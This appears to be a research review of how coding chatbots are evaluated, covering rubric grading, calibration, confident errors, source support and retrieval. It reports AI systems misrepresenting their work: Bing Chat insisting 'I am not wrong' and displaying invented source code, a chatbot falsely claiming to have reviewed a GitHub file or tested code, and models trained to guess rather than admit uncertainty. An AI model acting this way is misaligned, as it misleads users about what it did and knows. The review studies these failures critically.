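When graders add up points, several minor successes can make up for one serious failure. SWE Atlas prevents this in its 124 questions about codebases by requiring an answer to meet every item on its rubric, which averages 10.5 items. The best system, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 40.8% of the questions. The all-or-nothing rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how close a failed answer came to passing. It gave the same failing grade to GPT-5.4's answer about SimpleLogin, which lacked one experiment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which met a third of the rubric and relied on reading the code without running it.

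Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, keep partial credit but limit it. Each item i on the rubric has a weight wᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the work gets a mark cᵢ between 0 and 1 on each item. The score is then

- 0, if the work fails a "gate", a condition that nothing else can make up for;
- the smaller of Σwᵢcᵢ and a fixed cap, if it fails an essential item;
- Σwᵢcᵢ otherwise.

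The same scheme would suit the Python question. A rubric could give 0.4 for removing the duplicates, 0.3 for keeping the order, 0.2 for a true explanation and 0.1 for mentioning which items the method can't handle. The set method could earn 0.7 even though it loses the order the user asked to keep. If keeping the order is essential and the cap for losing it is 0.4, the set method earns 0.4. A gate could require the code to be in Python, so a perfect solution in Java would get 0.

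Vrdoljak and colleagues tested seven models as coding agents in October 2026, with five runs on each of 100 tasks. They chose the tasks for their difficulty, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on everyday questions. The four weakest models were hard to tell apart by full marks alone, which they earned in 1.0% to 3.8% of runs. With partial credit, one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was clearly ahead at 40.0%, compared with 32% to 34% for the other three.

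When two systems have similar average scores, the choice of measure can decide which one ranks higher. At the top, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 on only 9. Further down, Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 33.5% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 32.5%, but DeepSeek earned full marks in 3.0% of its runs and Qwen in 1.0%. Neither difference in averages is statistically significant. For a user who asks once and can't check the result, full marks in every run is a more useful measure than the average.

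### Language models as graders

The 15 rubrics in RubberDuckBench took 12 person-hours each to write, or about 180 hours in total, not counting the time to grade the full set of answers. A language model can apply the rubric to save grading time, but researchers disagree about how far to trust the result. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model judge every rubric item in SWE Atlas as yes or no. Vrdoljak and colleagues used model judgments in only 10 of their 100 tasks, for 0.85% of the total weight, because they were concerned about bias and reliability.

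In RubberDuckBench, a language model graded answers far less reliably than people did, with errors of over 20% in some cases. This is a reason for caution because the best and worst of the 20 models were only about 21 percentage points apart. Errors on single answers partly cancel out in an average, but not if the grader consistently favors certain models or a certain style.

The wording of the rubrics may be part of the problem. To decide whether an answer "states or implies" that a key could be missing, a grader has to judge what the answer suggests and also know how the program behaves. An item that asks for a single fact, such as whether the answer mentions that the method is `const`, is easier to grade correctly. The human graders agreed almost perfectly, but they had helped write the benchmark, and other programmers applying the same rubrics would probably agree less often.

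## What counts as a confident error, and whether readers notice

A confident error is a wrong answer, or the wrong part of a partially correct one, that a chatbot gives without any sign that it may be wrong. Suppose someone asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list and keep the order. One chatbot replies, "Use list(set(xs)), which keeps the order." Another replies, "You could use list(set(xs)), but I'm not sure that a set keeps the order, so test it first." Both suggest the same faulty code, but only the first makes a confident error, because the second tells the reader what to check.

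Almost all the evidence on this subject comes from chat models without search. The exception is one programmer's account of Bing Chat from 2023.

### Three kinds of confidence

"Confidence" can mean the tone of the text, the number the system gives when asked how sure it is, or the probability the model assigns to its words.

Readers see an answer's tone, which researchers can measure roughly by counting words. Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 2,000 Stack Overflow questions with human answers, using software that sorts words into categories such as tentativeness and certainty. Tentative words were about 10% less frequent in ChatGPT's answers, but words of certainty were not significantly more frequent. ChatGPT's confident tone therefore seems to have come more from leaving out doubts than from adding assurances, although the researchers did see phrases such as "this will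 certainly fix it". Human answers also warned of side effects more often. Word counts can't show whether a "might" refers to the faulty line or to something else, so someone has to read the answer to find out.

A researcher can ask the model to state its confidence in an answer as a number between 0 and 1. The model writes this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so the number is not guaranteed to reflect its internal probabilities. A researcher can also show the model two questions and ask which one it is more confident of answering. Many such comparisons can be combined to rank the questions by confidence, much as game results are used to rank chess players.

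The third kind comes from inside the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. If a model is split evenly between the dictionary method and a loop, it gives neither more than 50%, although both are right. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the only answers are A, B, C and D. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on such questions. The model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right after the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good responses.

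The three kinds of confidence can therefore differ. A model might assign an answer a 55% probability, report 90% confidence when asked, and write the answer in the same even tone it uses for everything.

Users of a search-engine chatbot normally have only the tone of an answer to show how confident the chatbot is. They can ask it to rate its confidence as a number, but they can't see the probabilities the model computes. Submitting the question several times is a rough substitute, because if the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence of correctness, since the chatbot can repeat an error from the same outdated web page in every run.

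### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure a system says it is and how often it is right. If a chatbot says "80%" on 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |a_g − c_g|

Here N is the number of answers, n_g is the number in group g, a_g is the share of that group that is right, and c_g is the group's average stated confidence. The Brier score works answer by answer instead:

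Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

In this formula p_i is the stated confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For both measures, lower is better. The following three invented chatbots each get six of ten answers right:

| Chatbot | Stated confidence and results | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% on five answers (3 right), 60% on five (3 right) | 0.15 | 0.285 |
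| Y | 60% on all ten (6 right) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Z | 80% on five answers (4 right), 40% on five (2 right) | 0 | 0.20 |

X is overconfident by 30 percentage points in its first group, which is half of the total, so its ECE is 0.15. It would have had a better Brier score (0.25) if it had assigned 50% confidence to every answer. Y and Z are both perfectly calibrated, but only Z's confidence numbers help the user decide which answers to check first. Z therefore has a better Brier score than Y, although both have an ECE of 0.

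ECE is also unreliable for small samples. In a group of five answers, the share of correct answers can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated chatbot that states 90% confidence in each answer will appear slightly miscalibrated.

Neither measure counts confident errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model could be wrong every time and still have a calibration error of zero, as long as it gave each answer 0% confidence. A model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error. To learn how often a chatbot misleads people, a researcher has to count the wrong answers it gives without a warning. Counting the right answers it gives with a warning is also useful, because a chatbot could avoid confident errors entirely by expressing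 doubt about everything.

### Which warnings count

Graders need a rule for deciding whether an answer contains a warning that it may be wrong. A workable rule is to count a warning only if a reader who took it seriously would check the part that is wrong.

By this rule, a general disclaimer doesn't count. Google's warning that AI Overviews make mistakes applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. A specific warning can help. If 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and it attaches specific warnings to 30 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, then half of the answers with a warning are wrong, compared with 5 of the other 70. If it attaches the 30 warnings at random, about a fifth of each group will be wrong, and the warnings won't help readers identify the wrong answers.

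A warning about the wrong thing doesn't count either. A chatbot might recommend the set method and add, "Note that this works only for hashable items." The note is true, but someone who follows it will check the items' types and still lose the order.

An invented package is a confident error even if the answer contains no word like "certainly". A package is a bundle of code that programmers can download, and an instruction to install one implies that it exists. Often the user finds out at once because the installation fails. But on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, anyone can publish a package under an unused name. If chatbots repeatedly invent the same name, an attacker could publish malicious code under it. The installation would then succeed, and the error would be harder to notice and far more harmful. Graders should therefore check what the package does as well as whether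 it exists, and record the date of the check.

Chatbots can also invent a feature of a real package. *Bing Chat argues and lies when it gets code wrong* (Prokopp, 2023) describes a case from February 2023, days after Microsoft introduced its search chatbot. Prokopp asked for Python code that would query a database service and write the results to a file piece by piece. Bing Chat used a function called `write_feather` with an `append` option, which the function doesn't have. One of the pages Bing Chat cited described a different function that does have such an option, so it may have confused the two.

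When Prokopp asked whether it was sure, the chatbot replied, "I am not wrong." As proof, it displayed code that it said was the function's source, but even that code had no `append` option. It then correctly named the file containing the real source code, which was completely different. The exchange shows how a real link can make invented code look more trustworthy, but it is one person's experience with a product that has changed greatly since, so it can't show how common such errors are.

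### Overconfidence in rarer programming languages

If a chatbot stated less confidence whenever a question was beyond its ability, users could treat low confidence as a warning. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests whether this happens with programming languages. The Dunning-Kruger effect is a pattern psychologists have reported in people, in which the least skilled overestimate themselves the most.

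The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B, multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. One question was which types of variable begin with a dollar sign in Perl. Most languages had about 1,000 questions, though Ceylon had only 90. The models gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and also compared pairs of questions. The researchers measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of right answers.

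Weaker models were more overconfident, and models were more overconfident in languages where they did poorly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript they were better calibrated or even underconfident. An answer about Prolog might therefore be much more likely to be wrong than an equally confident answer about Python.

The statistical evidence that models are more overconfident in rarer programming languages is less clear. The study cites a correlation of 0.797 between GitHub's ranking of languages by use and the models' confidence. The correlation uses confidence before subtracting how often the models were right, so it can't show overconfidence by itself.

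The study also calls the effect "much weaker" when models write code instead of choosing an answer. Its figures hardly support this, since the correlation is 0.734 for writing code in eight languages and 0.775 for the multiple-choice questions. Both figures also use a different definition of overestimation, the confidence a model states minus the confidence implied by its comparisons. The multiple-choice results for the six models exactly match those for the 37 languages, including a p-value far too small for six data points, so one set is presumably a copying mistake. The language-by-language comparison of confidence with accuracy is more convincing evidence.

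Even that pattern may arise simply because a model ignores the difference between its weak and strong languages, rather than because it misjudges the weak ones in particular. A model that reported 80% confidence on every question would be overconfident by 30 points in a language where it got half the answers right, and underconfident by 10 points in one where it got 90% right. The researchers leave open whether the effect is purely statistical. Either way, users face the same risk, because the stated confidence falls too little when accuracy drops.

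### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, have an explanation for why models so often guess when they could say that they don't know. Their argument has four premises:

1. Even if its training text contained no errors, a model would be unsure of some facts, because no pattern would allow it to work them out.
2. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
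3. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.
4. Developers choose their data, training methods and models partly by these scores.

They conclude that the usual way of developing models favors those that guess.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the first premise with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns. Programming has both kinds of fact. Python's syntax recurs in millions of files, while an option of a little-used library may appear in only a handful. This fits the errors that Kabir and colleagues found in ChatGPT's code, where misused functions and libraries were common and syntax errors were rare.

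The second premise is also well supported, at least for the ten influential benchmarks checked. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gave at most partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, a programming benchmark in which a model's change to a project either passes the tests or fails. The third premise follows from arithmetic, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns 0.

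The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. Companies plausibly try to raise the scores they publish, but the argument would be stronger if somebody had trained the same model under both kinds of scoring. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this. It trained models with a reward for saying "I don't know", tested them on mathematics problems among other tasks, and found that the size of the reward controlled how often the models declined to answer. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

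The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers. Consider two invented systems that each receive 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| System B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55% | 40 |

A is more accurate, but B scores higher if each wrong answer loses a point. In general, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 55 − 15L. The scores are equal at L = 0.2, so B is better whenever the penalty for an error is more than a fifth of the credit for a right answer. Because A answers every question, it gets five more right than B but also 25 more wrong, and for most users the extra right answers aren't worth the extra errors.

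The penalty also determines when a system should answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average and declining earns nothing. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%; with 3 it is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. For code, the right penalty depends on how the user would discover the error. A wrong option that stops the program with a clear message may take a minute to fix, while code that silently reorders a customer list may take days. The scheme doesn't cover partially correct answers, so they need a separate rule.

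The choice of scoring can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models without search on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that are mostly obscure and not about programming. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, though it made more than three times as many errors. If a point were subtracted for each error, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8.

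They also tried a simple precaution on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were not, it declined. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores, to within about a percentage point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
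| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more errors than right answers in every case. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

### Objections to the argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that changing the rewards can't solve the problem, because a language model has no means of telling when it lacks knowledge and "I don't know" is just another phrase it learns to produce in certain contexts. If that were the whole story, GPT-5-mini should have declined questions more or less at random, but whatever the mechanism, it was fairly good at picking out the ones it couldn't answer. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% of the questions, its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its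 wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It was thus right on only about 9% of the additional answers, compared with 43% of those it had originally chosen to give.

The objection still partly holds when the stakes are high. Kalai and colleagues told the four leading models in advance how many points they would lose for an error. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. A user who tells a chatbot to answer only if it is 90% sure should therefore expect fewer errors, but still more than one wrong answer in ten.

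Models may keep guessing even as they become more accurate and can use search. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model is. In programming, these include questions about private code that the chatbot can't see and questions that leave out a necessary detail, such as the version of a library. Search helps when the answer is online, but when it finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

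Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A model that avoids guessing on a test with a stated penalty may still guess in ordinary use. Their scheme also treats an answer as right, wrong or declined, although the most useful reply to a programmer is often in between. For example, a chatbot could give code it is sure of and mark one option as a guess. If the guess were wrong, the scheme would deduct as many points as if the chatbot had not marked it.

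### What readers notice

Confident errors do harm mainly when readers miss them. Kabir and colleagues had 12 programmers rate 56 pairs of answers, one in each pair by ChatGPT and the other by a human. The programmers missed the errors in 39% of the wrong answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers contained errors.

All 12 participants checked at least one answer by copying code or testing part of a solution on their own computers, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms or read documentation. They still tended to miss errors that were slow to check, such as those that required running the code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation.

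Seven participants said they had missed errors because the explanations seemed logical and insightful, or because the solutions were thorough and easy to read. Six cited their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between expertise and missed errors, but with 12 participants they could have detected only a very strong one.

The 39% also comes from so few judgments that the true figure could easily be more than ten percentage points higher or lower. Unlike ordinary users, participants knew they were judging correctness and had a human answer beside ChatGPT's, which should have made errors easier to spot. But they also weren't going to use the code in their own projects, where some errors would have shown up later. The answers came from GPT-3.5 in 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find.

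Readers can also be wrong about what a chatbot did to produce its answer. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025, later expanded), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues studied people's conversations with a free public chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not search the web or run code. The researchers used language models to search 11,429 conversations involving Python for signs of a misconception, then reviewed 754 by hand.

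In 450 of these, the user asked for something the chatbot could not do. In 221, the user wrote as if it could read web pages or other online material, and in 84 as if it could run code. The true numbers are probably higher because the first search must have missed some cases. A transcript also cannot prove what a user believed, since some users may have been testing the chatbot's limits.

The chatbot explicitly said that it lacked an ability in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The share was 62.9% when users wanted an image or other non-text output, but 25.3% when they expected internet access. It is easier to fake a summary of an unread page in text than to fake an image. In one conversation the chatbot claimed to have reviewed a file on GitHub, and in another it claimed to have tested its code on a website. Such claims are confident errors even if the code works, because they give the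 reader a false reason to skip a check.

Sometimes the chatbot did give a warning. Users often asked for a program to extract data from a particular web page, which requires knowing the labels in the page's code. The chatbot would invent the labels and add that they depended on the site's structure. This counts as a warning under the rule above, because a careful reader would check the labels. It was still misleading, because it omitted the fact that the chatbot had never seen the page.

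Invented results may also let a misconception persist. Of the IP addresses from which someone had asked the chatbot to use the web, 18% had such requests in more than one conversation. None of the 62 addresses used to request an image or other non-text output was used to do so again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people learn from failures they can see, but note that users who got a plain refusal may instead have left for a different tool. Today's search-engine chatbots can read web pages, but a user may still wrongly assume that the chatbot searched for a particular answer or ran a particular piece of code.

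How much warnings help is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which beginners assumed that generated code was correct even after a warning that it might contain bugs. This is reason to doubt general disclaimers, but a warning about a specific line may work better because it shows the reader where to look. Participants in Kabir's study asked for similarly practical help, such as links to official documentation and a way to run the code beside the answer. A direct test would give programmers the same faulty answer with and without a specific warning. It would also need correct answers with unnecessary warnings, to measure how often people reject correct code.

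## Whether the linked sources support the answer

A reader who doubts an answer can open its links. How much that helps depends on source support. A claim has source support if the linked pages contain the same claim, even if the claim is false. Correctness is a separate matter, so four combinations are possible:

| | The linked page supports the answer | The linked page does not support the answer |
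|---|---|---|
| Correct | The chatbot suggests `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` for removing duplicates and links to Python's manual, which explains `fromkeys` and the order of dictionary keys. | It gives the same code but links to a tutorial on sets that never mentions dictionaries. |
| Wrong | Someone who uses pandas 2.2 asks how to add a row to a table. The chatbot recommends `append` and links to the manual for version 1.3, which describes it accurately. | The chatbot claims that `list(set(xs))` keeps the order and links to Python's manual, which describes sets as unordered. |

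A reader who opens the link will see that the claim about sets is false. Opening the pandas link makes the wrong answer more convincing, because it leads to an official page that supports the answer, and only the version number shows that the page doesn't apply. Checking links can catch claims that a chatbot made up or misread, but it is unlikely to catch an accurate summary of the wrong page.

Another page may also disagree with the one the chatbot chose. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined Google search results about baby care and pregnancy. Some results pages showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, an older kind of highlighted answer that Google extracts from a web page. The two were inconsistent with each other on 33% of these pages.

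An answer usually makes several claims, and its links may support only some of them. Full support for a whole answer is therefore much rarer than support for a single claim.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Three audits from 2026 tested real search chatbots, but none of them focused on programming questions. Two examined the links in Google's AI Overviews.

At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 obscure factual questions in SimpleQA in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Times article, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56%.

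The figures on support come from far fewer than 4,326 searches. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, reports that the company assessed only 1,609 of the later overviews, those whose links all pointed to a specific passage it could find. Of these, 630 were correct with full support and 842 were correct with at least one unsupported claim. So 57% of the correct answers lacked full support, which is consistent with the newspaper's "more than half".

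The reported rise from 37% to 56% is based on only 158 questions that Oumi could compare in both rounds. Both percentages are out of all 158 answers, including wrong ones; among correct answers alone, the share without full support rose from about 42% to 60%. A change of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but questions with easily checked links may not be typical.

Oumi counted an overview as correct if it got the requested fact right, even if it added a false detail. Oumi used GPT-5 to check the overviews against known answers, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the linked sources supported them. Webb reports that a manual check of 25 accurate overviews found few mistakes by HallOumi++, but that sample is too small to rule out a substantial error rate.

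Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result on a fact-checked version of the test. This largely answers the complaint about wrong answers, but questions about obscure dates still don't represent ordinary searches well, let alone searches about code.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used searches closer to everyday use. They ran 55,393 searches on trending topics between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The pages clearly supported 84.6% of 98,020 claims and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms.

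The remaining 11.0% of claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, such as one that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the source described a flight around it without entering orbit. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

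Two human annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts, and their final labels matched 98 of them. The larger uncertainty comes from pages the researchers could not read properly. They skipped social media and video sites, and weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers collected them. If the skipped sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Technology, the category closest to programming, had only 86 overviews, and some of those were about the weather.

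Oumi found support for 67% of claims, and Xu and colleagues found support for 89%. Part of the gap probably comes from how they checked. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google linked to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page could count as unsupported. Xu and colleagues searched the whole page. The two audits also used different questions and judging models.

The results are much closer for whole overviews. In Oumi's sample, 39% were correct and fully supported, while 41.9% were fully supported in the larger audit by Xu and colleagues. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because Oumi counted about three claims per overview and Xu and colleagues counted about thirteen. Both results suggest that readers who open the links will often not find support for something the overview claims.

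### The wrong page or a wrong reading

Audits of links don't show why an answer went wrong. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes by asking six chatbots with web search, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, about news the BBC had published the same day. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, and average accuracy was 88.1%. In a one-day check, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower without answer options.

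Of the 1,497 errors, 38.8% occurred because the chatbot found no sufficiently relevant material, and 32.7% because it relied on a source about the same topic that gave different details. In one case, it used English-language sources that put Indian sailors at 10–12% of the world's merchant mariners, instead of a BBC Hindi article that gave 7%. Misreading the right source caused only 3.3% of errors. In another 8.2%, the chatbot had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs.

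These percentages are approximate because three language models assigned the causes, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. A "retrieval failure" can also be the fault of the chatbot's model as well as the search engine, since the model writes the queries and chooses among the results. Still, the mistake about sailors closely resembles the `append` answer for pandas, because in both cases the chatbot accurately reports a source that answers a slightly different question.

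Switching off search lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points on questions about recent news in the United States and Canada. For programming questions, a similar drop seems likely only when they concern recent changes.

The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false premise. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in real news stories, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organization, and included "Insufficient information to answer" among the options. They tested four models:

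| Model | Accuracy on these questions | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. The scores for false premises may understate how useful some replies would be in a conversation, because Claude often pointed out the problem in its reasoning but still picked a wrong option. A user who read that reasoning would at least have had a warning. Each model answered only 100 such questions, all in English.

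Programmers also ask questions with false premises, such as "Which option makes a Python set keep its order?" when no such option exists. A chatbot that accepts the premise may find a page about a separate package for ordered sets and attribute that package's features to Python's built-in sets. The news audit is a reason to test for this, but the error rates may be quite different for code.

### What changes when the subject is code

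Users can check suggested code by running it, which they can't do with news. If the code passes good tests, it matters little whether a linked page contains the same lines. Links matter more for claims that a quick run can't settle, such as whether a library still receives security updates or whether its developers plan to remove a function.

Links to documentation are harder to check because several versions of the same page can be online at once. A grader who finds `append` in the pandas 1.3 manual could mark a claim about it as supported, but that is misleading if the user has version 2.2. The grader should record which version the page covers as well as whether it contains the claim.

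*RAG-Reflect* (2026) cites research showing that many Stack Overflow answers become obsolete and are never updated, even when a commenter points out the problem. In its example, a commenter warns that Python 3 has deprecated the `compiler` module. A deprecated module is one its developers advise against using, usually because they plan to remove it. A chatbot that retrieves the answer without its comments will miss the warning.

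Updating an answer doesn't update the copies people have already made. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) describes an accepted answer from 2016 that received a more efficient version in 2018. In an initial search of GitHub, 7 of 10 projects still used the old version. That version worked, so this is evidence that old advice persists, not that it breaks programs. But a chatbot that looks at several projects could wrongly count the copies as independent confirmation.

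Language models also learn outdated functions from their training data. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library functions GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so this percentage is weak evidence about current models.

A deprecated function may still run, so the error rate depends on whether graders accept it. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored code twice, once accepting deprecated functions and once rejecting them. With retrieved documentation, rejecting them lowered the score by 3.66 percentage points, the smallest drop among the methods it compared. The documentation may have led the model to use current functions.

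### When documentation helps

The closest evidence on retrieval for programming comes from experiments that give a model documentation or let a coding agent search. These experiments test whether the code works but don't check whether links support an explanation. A search-engine chatbot has to find the pages itself and usually can't run the code, so its results could be worse.

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, wrote 328 Python problems that each require a particular version of a library. One asks for a violin plot, a kind of chart, in version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library. GPT-4o-mini used an option called `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favor of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, so its answer failed the test. The researchers compared models working alone with models that received retrieved documentation. Separately, they showed models the error message from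 a short test and let them correct their code:

| Model | Alone | With documentation | With an error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |

Documentation helped all four models, but the error message from a failed test helped them more. The comparison somewhat favors error messages, because models that received them got a second attempt at problems they had failed. Retrieval also found only about half of the relevant documents in a collection of just 536, so better retrieval might have produced larger gains from documentation.

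Live web search was less successful. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems alone, but only 23.9% to 33.5% as an agent with web search, depending on the search tool. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same with and without search. The agents also worked differently from the plain models, so search may not have caused GPT-4o's drop. When the agents could also run code, their scores rose in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool.

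Even the right documentation doesn't guarantee working code. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries and tested 11 models trained before those changes. When given only a short description of a change, the models at least tried to follow it in 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of those attempts ran without an error. When the models also had the full documentation, these figures rose to 92.87% and 66.36%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the share of all cases in which the model tried to follow the change and the code ran roughly doubled, from about 32% to 62%. Running without an error is a low standard, since the output can still be wrong.

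Documentation helped most with new and replacement functions. The models had more trouble when a familiar function kept its name but took different arguments, perhaps because they fell back on the usage they had learned. For these functions, documentation lowered the share of CodeLlama-13B's attempts that ran from 41.90% to 14.29%. Asking this small, older model to reason through the documentation and then check its own code raised the share to 64.17%. Across all 11 models and all types of change, these two steps raised the average share of attempts that ran from about 66% to 74%.

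### When search adds little

*GitChameleon 2.0* and *When LLMs Lag Behind* used documents chosen for their tasks. Retrieval can help much less when a system has to determine what to look up. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), adding retrieved descriptions of functions and their arguments raised the share of code that passed its tests by at most 1.03 percentage points, and for some models the share fell slightly. The paper offers two explanations. The search used the wording of the task, which described a goal rather than the functions needed to reach it. The retrieved text could also conflict with what the model had learned about another version.

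A programmer who asks for "a smoother violin plot" has the same problem. The question doesn't mention `bw_adjust`, and a search for smooth plots may return many pages that don't mention it either. For a popular library, the model may produce the name without finding it in a source. This fits earlier research, summarized in *DeepGroundRepair* (2026), which found that documentation helps most with less common libraries and that irrelevant material can make code worse.

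Stronger agents can gain more from search, though the gains vary by task. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 on 500 large programming tasks. A prompt that encouraged it to search raised its average score from 48.48 to 56.65. The score rose by 19.4 points on tasks that required scientific or engineering knowledge, 4.2 points on updating a project for a new library version, and 0.1 points on writing a whole project from a specification. Chen and colleagues report that agents often found information but failed to turn it into precise changes that fit the installed version.

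Agents may also make little use of official documentation, even when they can read it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions with 3,033 uses of documentation. API references, the official descriptions of a library's functions and their arguments, accounted for 1.3% of these uses. Instruction files for agents and the agents' own working notes accounted for 60.5%. Access to the right page doesn't ensure that a system will open it, though search-engine chatbots may behave differently from the agents in these sessions.

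## When a rewording asks the same question

Someone who asks for "a smoother violin plot" and someone who asks about `bw_adjust` may need the same line of code but get different answers. Whether the answers should agree depends on how the questions differ. A rewording starts a new session, unlike a follow-up, which the chatbot reads along with the earlier messages.

### Four kinds of rewording

Take the question "How do I remove duplicates from a Python list and keep the order?" There are four kinds of rewording:

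| Kind | Example | Does a correct answer stay correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | "How can I drop repeated items from a Python list without rearranging it?" | Yes. |
| A condition added | "The items are themselves lists." | Not always. The dictionary method now fails. |
| A detail removed | The question without "and keep the order" | Usually, but the set method is now correct too. |
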